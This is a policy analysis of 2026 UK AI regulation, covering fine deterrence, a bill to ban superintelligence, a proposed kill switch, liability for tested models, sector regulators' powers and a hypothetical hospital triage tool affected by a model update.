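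A large maximum fine deters a company only if the company thinks the fine is likely enough. If skipping a test earned the £20 billion company an extra £300 million, the EU's maximum would outweigh the gain only if the company saw a more than 50 per cent chance of receiving the full fine. Under the Online Safety Act's formula, a chance above 15 per cent would be enough. Neither formula works well on a laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales, because the laboratory would face only the fixed sum. For that kind of company, the power to delay a release is probably the stronger threat.

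### The bill to prohibit superintelligence

Sobel's bill, introduced on 8 September 2026, would prohibit artificial superintelligence outright, regardless of whether a model had passed its tests. ControlAI's draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can overpower, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Intentionally or recklessly developing such a system, or intentionally deploying or operating one, would carry a sentence of up to life imprisonment. On conviction, a court would order the system's weights to be forfeited and normally destroyed.

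The draft also controls three kinds of "precursor", because a ban that began only when such a system existed would come too late. The first is resources, above all computing power. The home secretary could make large suppliers keep registers of who obtained it and why. The second is AI systems' skills in attacking computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, including filtering their training data. The third is automated AI research. A company would commit an offence if it intentionally let AI systems shape the aims or methods of that research without a person approving each important stage in advance.

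These controls would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. A model that becomes better at programming usually becomes better at breaking into computers. Under the draft, a material improvement in such a skill creates a presumption of substantial risk. A prosecutor relying on recklessness would also have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly or carried on unreasonably. The court would have to consider any test results the developer had ignored.

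The draft also provides for two kinds of stop order. A suspension notice has no maximum length and requires a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that its work might contribute to superintelligence. An emergency direction requires no breach, lasts up to six months, and can be renewed if the minister gives Parliament reasons. Companies cannot appeal either order to a tribunal and can only seek judicial review, which is too little protection against an order that could close a company's main business.

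In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI that would leave other AI development alone. Miotti says slowing down would only postpone the danger. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers left room for narrower measures on national security risks.

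A ban that covers only work in Britain would not stop most of the companies Miotti is worried about. Its supporters know this, and the draft would require ministers to seek an international agreement. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would let the authorities break up companies as well as imprison executives for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The British draft does not include the power to break up companies. Sanders's bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions, a definition that would be even harder to test than Sobel's.

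The Commons listed Sobel's bill for second reading on Friday 13 November 2026. MPs probably did not debate it that day, though published reports leave the outcome unclear. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate on 19 November as the chamber's first on that subject, which would be wrong if MPs had debated the bill six days earlier. Lack of parliamentary time is the usual reason such bills fail, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel's bill had not become law by early December.

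### The dispute over a kill switch

Peers proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let ministers order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre, as a last resort, if it posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The power would have applied whether or not the system was superintelligent. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office rejected the plan in September, arguing that people could still develop or misuse the systems elsewhere.

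Supporters can answer that a shutdown doesn't have to turn AI off everywhere to be useful. Sobel's argument for his own version, in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, began with coordinated cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure. If hundreds of agents were attacking the NHS from a data centre in Slough, shutting them down there would help even if copies of the same model were running in Texas.

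However, the same data centre might also run a hospital's records system. In TechRadar, an executive at the data company ThoughtSpot argued that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so stopping them all to deal with one agent could do more damage than the agent. He preferred to revoke the passwords and network connections the agent was using. Miller gives a small example from HelmGuard, whose defences blocked one of its own agents when it tried to fetch secrets from a live system.

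A minister with a kill switch would have had no reason to use it during the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only six days after it ended. Attackers could also try to hijack equipment that can shut down a data centre remotely.

The government's objection to a general off switch is convincing, but it does not justify rejecting a narrower power. Ministers could be allowed to order a British data centre to disconnect a named system or customer for 72 hours, with a judge's approval needed to extend the order. This would help only occasionally, since many attacks will come from abroad or end before anyone notices them. It would still be quicker than asking a foreign developer for help during an attack.

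### Testing and civil liability

If a hospital sued Kestrel's developer for losses from an attack, the developer might argue that the model had passed every required test. In an English negligence case, following the regulations is evidence that a company took reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, though it is doubtful whether it covers software supplied over the internet. The Act provides a defence if complying with the law caused the defect, but passing a test would rarely cause one.

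Developers have a reasonable argument for a stronger shield. They can't predict every use of a general-purpose model, and one successful attack could produce claims from thousands of people. A clear legal benefit would also encourage them to cooperate with testers.

A complete shield from liability would nevertheless remove the reason to do more than the tests require. Suppose Kestrel passes but then causes ten incidents a year, costing £200,000 each. A better safeguard would cost £1.5 million a year and prevent nine of them, saving £1.8 million. A developer that had to pay for the harm would buy the safeguard, but a shielded developer would save £1.5 million by going without it, leaving victims with £1.8 million in avoidable losses. The shield would also work against the Joint Committee on Human Rights' aim, reported in LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of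 AI*, of giving people a route to redress when something goes wrong.

The better rule would treat a pass as evidence of reasonable care, but only for the harm tested and the version that passed. Passing a biology test would not help the developer in a case about a cyber-attack. The developer should lose that benefit if it hid a bad result or knew of a fault that the test missed.

A failed test should not make the developer automatically liable. If the developer found a danger, delayed the release and fixed the fault, its records would be good evidence of care. Those records might also contain an engineer's warning that managers ignored, so a claimant should be able to obtain them through the court. The judge should keep any dangerous technical details confidential.

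## Model-level duties and sector regulation

A patient harmed by a hospital's AI tool would probably sue the hospital first, not Kestrel's developer. Regulators would also start with the hospital and the firm that sold it the tool, because British law mostly treats AI as a product used for a particular purpose. A model-testing Act would add a second layer of law, and Parliament would have to decide how the two fit together.

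### Five principles for existing regulators

The Conservative government set out the British approach in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning a way to challenge a harmful decision and get a remedy

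The principles have no legal force of their own. A regulator that thinks an AI tool is unfair has to find a breach of a law it already enforces, such as equality or data protection law. The government said in the white paper that it expected an Act would eventually require regulators to have regard to the principles, but no government has introduced a bill to do this.

Labour kept the sector-based approach. In a Lords debate on 4 June (Hansard, 2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd said that regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors. She also argued that a single AI regulator for legal services would risk duplicating the work of existing bodies. In January, the government had written to 19 regulators, asking each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI.

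Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for an AI Act, asked what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. Recruitment comes close to being such a field. The equality and data protection regulators can both act against an employer whose software discriminates, but employers do not need approval from either before buying it.

A Commons committee asked in 2023 for an analysis of such gaps. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked in February 2026 whether anyone had finished it, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had not seen a single review of the gaps in AI regulation. His department had looked for gaps one harm at a time and found one gap, in online safety. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had done the same.

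### What regulators can already compel

Several regulators have strong powers to demand tests or evidence. Most of these powers apply to a developer only when it also does something else, such as running an online service.

| Regulator | What it can require | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA (medicines and medical devices) | Evidence before sale that medical software is safe and works as claimed | The application provider, and a developer only if it gives its model a medical purpose |
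| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | Tests of whether a critical supplier can keep its services running | Banks as deployers, and a developer only if the Treasury designates it |
| Ofcom (online safety) | Tests and live demonstrations of a regulated service | The service's provider, which may also be the developer |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | A specified test or demonstration | A few very large companies, including Google |
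| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Access to premises, systems and documents, to assess the use of personal data | Any organisation that data protection law covers, including some developers |

The MHRA's regime is the closest to approval before release. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. The manufacturer must assess the risks, gather clinical evidence and show that the product meets the legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices largely make this judgement themselves, but for all other devices an approved body designated by the MHRA must check the work.

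The manufacturer's stated purpose for a product determines whether medical device rules apply. If Kestrel's developer sells it as a general model and makes no medical claims for it, the developer isn't a medical device manufacturer, even if doctors regularly ask Kestrel about symptoms. However, a firm that builds a diagnostic tool on Kestrel does count as a medical device manufacturer.

The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a voluntary programme launched in 2024 in which companies work with the agency and other experts on difficult regulatory questions about their AI products. One early participant used a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines. Taking part does not amount to approval. The programme helps the MHRA learn how such products fail, but gives it no right to examine the underlying models.

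Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, financial regulators can impose duties directly on a supplier that the Treasury has designated as a critical third party. The Treasury can designate a company if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated company must test how it would cope with severe disruption, manage changes to its services carefully and report serious incidents. If enough banks came to depend on Kestrel, its developer could qualify. But the tests would mainly show whether Kestrel stays available and secure. In January 2026, a year after the detailed rules took effect, the Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies.

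Ofcom can require a regulated online service to let it watch remotely, in real time, how the service's systems work, including during a test. This power would suit AI well if the Online Safety Act covered every chatbot. Narayan told the human rights committee that the Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites, but not chatbots outside those categories. In the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, ministers sought a power to close that gap.

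The gap mattered in January 2026, when Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that users had made with the chatbot Grok. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the stand-alone Grok service because of how the Act treats chatbots. The ICO, however, could investigate Grok's developer, xAI, and in February it opened investigations into both X and xAI over their use of personal data.

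The ICO's main tool for such work is the assessment notice under the Data Protection Act 2018, which can require an organisation to admit inspectors and let them observe how it processes personal data. The ICO can issue one to a developer that trains on personal data if British data protection law applies to that developer. In practice, the application provider is often the easier target. In 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice to the social media company Snap over My AI, a chatbot Snap had built on an OpenAI model. Snap then produced a fuller risk assessment.

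Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can order a company to perform a specified demonstration or test, and to change its usual conduct while doing so. The order must serve the CMA's work on competition in digital markets, and the company must be designated in one of those markets or under investigation for designation. The CMA first designated Google in October 2025, for general search. The designation included the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. According to Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026), a bill that would have revised the CMA's powers to request information about algorithms now appears unlikely to proceed.

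The human rights committee's complaint that regulators cannot test AI systems before release is therefore right about general-purpose models but slightly too broad for medical software. The MHRA doesn't usually run the tests itself, but a manufacturer can't lawfully sell the product without evidence. None of the five regimes requires a developer to find out before release whether its model would help someone attack a power station.

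### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The government's main new proposal for AI in the 2026 King's Speech was a power, in the Regulating for Growth Bill, for ministers to create regulatory sandboxes. In these, approved businesses could try out a product on real customers while temporarily exempt from certain laws or subject to modified versions of them. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), published on 7 September, promised that the powers would be ready to use in 2027.

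Under the government's guidance *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), officials identify a law that blocks an innovation, and ministers legislate for a sandbox. Businesses apply, agree the limits and safeguards, and run their trials under supervision. Officials can pause or stop a trial if risks emerge. If the results are good, ministers can legislate to make the change permanent. One planned scheme, the AI Growth Lab, would bring several regulators together to oversee products that fall within more than one regulator's remit.

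Narayan said the government had consulted on "red lines" for the Growth Lab and that human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property were at the top of his list. In a written answer in May, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, ministers confirmed only that they did not intend the powers to cover intellectual property. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones warned in June that the plan to disapply laws permanently after a successful pilot risked becoming a power grab by ministers.

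Basing permanent legal changes on trials of products built on general-purpose models is also difficult because the underlying model can change during or after the trial. Suppose a trial handles 30,000 cases in a year without a serious failure. By the rule used earlier for clean results, the failure rate is probably below 0.01 per cent. But if the developer replaced the model twice during the year, the latest version has handled only about 10,000 of those cases, so its failure rate is probably below 0.03 per cent. The version that customers use after Parliament changes the law may have handled none of them. The Growth Lab could partly solve this by admitting only products whose developer agrees to announce model changes, and by recording which version handled each case.

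The bill would also give leading regulators a statutory mandate to prioritise growth without undermining their core functions, and let ministers define what growth means in each regulator's field. City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda* lists the Health and Safety Executive as an example of these regulators. Sector regulators would then have a reason to approve AI products quickly while they have little information about the models inside them.

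### A triage tool after a model update

Suppose a software firm has built a triage tool on Kestrel for hospital emergency departments. It reads a nurse's notes on each arriving patient and suggests one of five levels of urgency. The nurse makes the final decision. An approved body has checked the tool, and a large NHS hospital uses it.

Kestrel's developer then updates the model. The new version scores better on medical exam questions but is more cautious about drawing conclusions from thin evidence, so in the triage tool it puts more patients in the middle of the scale. The tool now marks 94 per cent of critically ill patients as urgent, down from 97 per cent. If the hospital sees 2,000 such patients a year, the tool would miss 120 instead of 60. Nurses would catch some of these errors, but perhaps fewer if they have come to trust the tool.

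| Party | What it knows | What it can test | Main law that applies | Must it retest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What it changed in Kestrel, but not how the triage tool uses it | Kestrel's general abilities and safeguards | No British testing duty; its contract; data protection law if it handles personal data | Only if the contract requires it |
| Software firm | Its own instructions to Kestrel and its clinical results, but not why Kestrel changed | The whole tool, on stored patient records | Medical Devices Regulations 2002; NHS clinical safety standard for manufacturers | Yes, before the new version reaches patients |
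| Hospital | Its own patients, staff and working methods, but perhaps not that Kestrel has changed | The tool in local use | NHS clinical safety standard for deployers; data protection, equality and negligence law | It must review its own safety case, once it knows |
| Approved body | What the firm has submitted | The firm's evidence and procedures | Its designation by the MHRA | No, but it reviews significant changes |

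The software firm has the main duty to retest because it put the tool on the market under its own name. Legally, Kestrel is a component the firm chose. The firm's quality system must control changes to the product, so the firm should not let the developer swap the model without a check. A careful firm would use a fixed, dated version of Kestrel and move to the new one only after testing it.

Staying on one version only delays the problem, because developers eventually retire old models. If Kestrel's developer gives six months' notice, the firm has that long to test the replacement, change its instructions to Kestrel and obtain any new approval. With two weeks' notice, it may have to choose between an untested tool and no tool. An old version can also keep a security flaw that the update was meant to fix. For foreseeable changes, the firm could agree in advance with the approved body on a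 plan that sets out which tests an update must pass. The MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts published principles for such plans in 2023.

The hospital would struggle to detect the fault alone. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the tool's sensitivity from 97 to 94 per cent, it would need results from about 750 critically ill patients under each version. It sees 2,000 such patients a year, so collecting results for the new version would take four and a half months, during which the tool would miss about 22 more patients than the old version would have. Twenty hospitals pooling their results would detect the fall in about a week, but they would need the same 750 cases, so the tool would still miss about 22 extra patients across them.

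A software firm with 750 suitable records from past patients could run both versions of the model on them in a day and find the problem before the new one was used for any patient. This is a strong reason to require the firm to test before it switches models. But the firm needs to know that there is a new version, and only the developer can tell it.

A testing Act that covered Kestrel would not, by itself, have caught this fault. If the update counted as a material change, the developer would repeat its tests of whether Kestrel helps with weapons and cyber-attacks, and Kestrel might pass them all. The higher exam score would also make the update look safe for medicine. The developer could not reasonably test every product its customers have built, but it could warn them that the new version is more cautious.

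### Responsibility between developer and deployer

The law gives the hospital much of the responsibility and Kestrel's developer very little. According to Mondaq's summary of the human rights committee's findings, current laws put the burden on deployers because they apply mainly at the point of deployment. The government's written evidence to the committee likewise said that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out in the February hearing that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities. An NHS hospital using the triage tool must respect its patients' rights under the Act, but a private employer using Kestrel to sort job applications does not have the same duty. Narayan replied that equality law covers private employers.

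Contracts can move more of the risk away from the developer. Suppose a patient whom the tool missed suffers brain damage, and the hospital settles the claim for £3 million. The hospital seeks to recover this from the software firm, which had switched to the new Kestrel without testing it. The firm says the developer should have warned it, but their contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, or £200,000. The developer therefore pays at most £200,000, and the firm or the hospital bears at least £2.8 million. British law stops a business from using a contract to escape liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, but that protection may not apply if the contract comes under American law.

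The patient never signed that contract, so the cap doesn't bind them. They could sue the developer directly, but would have to prove that it owed them a duty of care and breached it. To prove this, they would need evidence about a model they had never seen. The Joint Committee on Human Rights therefore argued that responsibility to prevent harm "should sit with those who are best able to do so".

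Developers can fairly reply that a firm selling a medical product is paid to make it safe. If Kestrel's developer were liable for every missed patient, it might forbid medical use or charge hospitals far more. The software firm would also have less reason to test its product if someone else always paid for the harm.

The committee's principle allows the developer to share the risk with other parties. In the triage case, the developer was best placed to give notice, the firm to test the tool, and the hospital to watch how nurses used it. A law that gave each party its own task would fit the principle. The developer would pay if it changed Kestrel without warning or hid a known weakness, and a contract could not cap that liability. The firm would pay if it received the warning and did not retest.

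Redress matters as well as prevention. When Lord Murray asked whether existing routes to redress could cope with very large-scale harm, Narayan said he worried that automation might help offenders faster than it helped enforcers. The government has created a fund to improve regulators' AI skills. That may help them investigate the triage tool, but more skilled staff at the MHRA would not change the developer's contract.

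### Three ways to join the layers

Parliament could connect a testing Act to sector regulation in three ways. It could require developers to give application providers evidence about their models. It could have one body approve the model and require sector regulators to accept that approval. Or it could keep the two regimes separate and require the officials who run them to share information.

| | Gaps | Duplicated testing | False reassurance |
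|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence passed down | Attackers who use the model directly; firms that can't interpret the evidence | Little | Moderate, if a firm treats the evidence as proof about its own product |
| Approval that sector regulators must accept | Anything the approval did not examine | Least | Greatest |
| Separate regimes that share information | Uses with no sector regulator; information that arrives late | Most | Least, if regulators read what they receive |

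The EU already uses a version of the first arrangement. Article 53 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. But the information they must provide is mostly technical description, not the results of safety evaluations.

A British version should include the test results that matter to application providers, the conditions under which they hold, known weaknesses, and notice of changes. In the triage case, the firm would learn that Kestrel had become more cautious and would know what to look for. Passing evidence down also saves money. Suppose 200 British products use Kestrel, each made by a different firm, and a test of whether it reveals personal data from its training costs £50,000. The developer can run the test once and share the result, whereas the firms would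 spend £10 million running it separately. Each firm would still need to test its own product, because no evidence from the developer can replace that test. At £20,000 each, these product tests would cost £4 million in total.

The main weakness is that whoever receives the evidence may be unable to act on it. If a jailbreak helps criminals attack hospital networks, the software firm can do nothing about it, because the misuse doesn't pass through its triage tool. Someone other than the developer's customers has to examine that danger. A regulator or independent evaluator should also be able to check the report, because the developer would be assessing its own model.

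Binding approval is attractive to business because a developer would deal with one authority, and no sector regulator could reopen its decision. Aviation has a limited form of it. An aircraft engine can have its own type certificate, so the aircraft manufacturer doesn't have to certify the engine's design again, but it must still show that the engine works safely in the aircraft. This works because an engine has well-defined limits for temperature, thrust and the like. Nobody can yet describe a general-purpose model's limits so precisely.

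If the MHRA had to accept Kestrel's approval as proof that the model was safe, it might have no grounds to question an approved update that made triage worse. Parliament could avoid this by making the approval binding only on narrow questions. For example, an approval might establish that a particular version of Kestrel had passed the required cyber tests, but it should never establish that Kestrel is suitable for medicine. The approval should also lapse after a material change.

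Separate regimes would let the MHRA reach its own view but would duplicate some work. A duty to share information would also help officials recognise a fault that appears in several sectors. If one Kestrel update causes two unusual incidents a year in each of ten sectors, each regulator may attribute its two to chance. An official who saw all 20, with the model version recorded for each, would be much more likely to trace them to the update.

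Ofcom, the CMA, the ICO and the Financial Conduct Authority already work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but the MHRA is not a member. Narayan said that AISI often speaks to Ofcom. The law limits what regulators may pass on from companies, so an Act would need to state what they may share, with whom and how quickly. Regulators would also need to be able to pass warnings on to companies, because otherwise the triage firm would not receive them.

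Passing evidence down to the software firm looks like the best foundation, because that firm is the party that can test before patients are at risk. This arrangement also needs a duty on regulators to share information, so that someone can notice faults that no single firm would see. Binding approval should be rare. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did not choose between these arrangements, but it asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws on AI will work together.

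### Can sector regulators do the whole job?

Sector regulators have the stronger claim to regulate when the danger depends on how a model is used. The MHRA knows how a missed stroke harms a patient, and the financial regulators know how a bank can mistreat a borrower. Lord Markham, a Conservative peer, said in the June debate that he thought one AI regulator could not act across fields as different as health, defence and education. *AI & Human Rights* (2026), by the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, similarly warns that a central body could lack specialist knowledge and impose the same approach on every industry.

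Existing law is also flexible. The ICO thinks it can cope within its own field, and the CMA has shown it can influence Google, one of the largest developers. Lord Black of Brentwood, who chairs the News Media Association, told peers in June that after the CMA imposed binding requirements on Google's search business, the company said it would give publishers more control over their work worldwide. He took this as evidence that proportionate regulation does not drive big technology companies away.

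These arguments all concern applications or markets, and they leave open which sector regulator would deal with a person who uses Kestrel at home to design a weapon. Baroness Lloyd's reasons for regulating at the point of use also leave this open, because regulators' knowledge of their own sectors helps little when the harm begins outside all of them. In the same debate, the Bishop of Hereford said that the risks experts warn about are "not sector specific" and that guardrails should apply at the point of development.

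Even within a sector, the MHRA regulates the triage tool only as a product. It can take action against the software firm after the update, but it has no clear power to make Kestrel's developer announce the next update. In October 2025, expert witnesses told the human rights committee that the government's approach would fail to deal with AI's "highly scalable" harms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*. A fault in a shared model is such a harm because one change can affect hospitals, banks and employers on the same day.

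The government has partly accepted that sector law isn't enough. An opinion article in Computer Weekly in the spring listed four areas, including frontier AI and chatbots, in which it said ministers had indicated they needed new Acts. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the group and others wrote to the prime minister to complain about the government's continued failure to deliver regulation based on human rights.

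Sector regulation can therefore handle the triage tool reasonably well if the developer has to cooperate, but it cannot replace tests of what an attacker could do with Kestrel. A testing Act should not try to replace sector regulation either, because its tests would provide little evidence of whether a nurse in a busy emergency department can rely on the tool.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill, would have coordinated the existing regulators without taking over their work. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it lapsed when that session ended.

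The bill would have created an AI Authority to make sure that regulators took account of AI and followed a consistent approach. The Authority would have looked for gaps in regulators' responsibilities, reviewed whether existing laws could cope with AI, and accredited independent auditors. It would have been required to have regard to a set of principles, including the white paper's five and the principle that businesses that develop, deploy or use AI should test it "thoroughly and transparently".

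Ministers would also have had to make regulations requiring businesses that developed, deployed or used AI to have an AI officer responsible for its safe and fair use, and to let accredited auditors examine their systems. The regulations would have required developers to give the Authority a record of the data and intellectual property they used in training.

In the triage case, the Authority could have brought the MHRA and the ICO together, found that nobody had a duty to announce model updates, and asked ministers to create that duty. An auditor might have noticed that the software firm switched versions without testing. Because the audit rule also covered developers, the scheme went beyond coordinating the regulation of applications.

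As a testing law, the bill was much weaker. It did not specify tests for dangerous capabilities, set a limit on acceptable risk, or give the Authority power to stop a release. Its requirement for an AI officer could also have burdened a small shop that used a chatbot to answer customers, unless the regulations exempted the shop. A separate Act could put the testing duties on frontier developers and leave the Authority to coordinate everyone else.

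Other peers prefer a lighter version. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, said in the June debate that he wanted a short Act requiring existing regulators to apply the principles, with no single AI regulator. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, wanted one set of principles adjusted for each sector, preferably under a single regulator. Mondaq reports that in the debates on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Lord Birt proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend bringing new sectors under the rules. Lord Holmes supported the proposal, but the government again rejected a single regulator.

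Lord Harper's version would be quick to pass and would give the principles some legal force, but it would not help in a field with no regulator, and each regulator would still interpret the principles separately. The search for gaps is probably the most useful part of Lord Holmes's bill, and the government could begin it without an Act. The search would give the minister for AI the single list of gaps that he told MPs and peers in February he had never seen.
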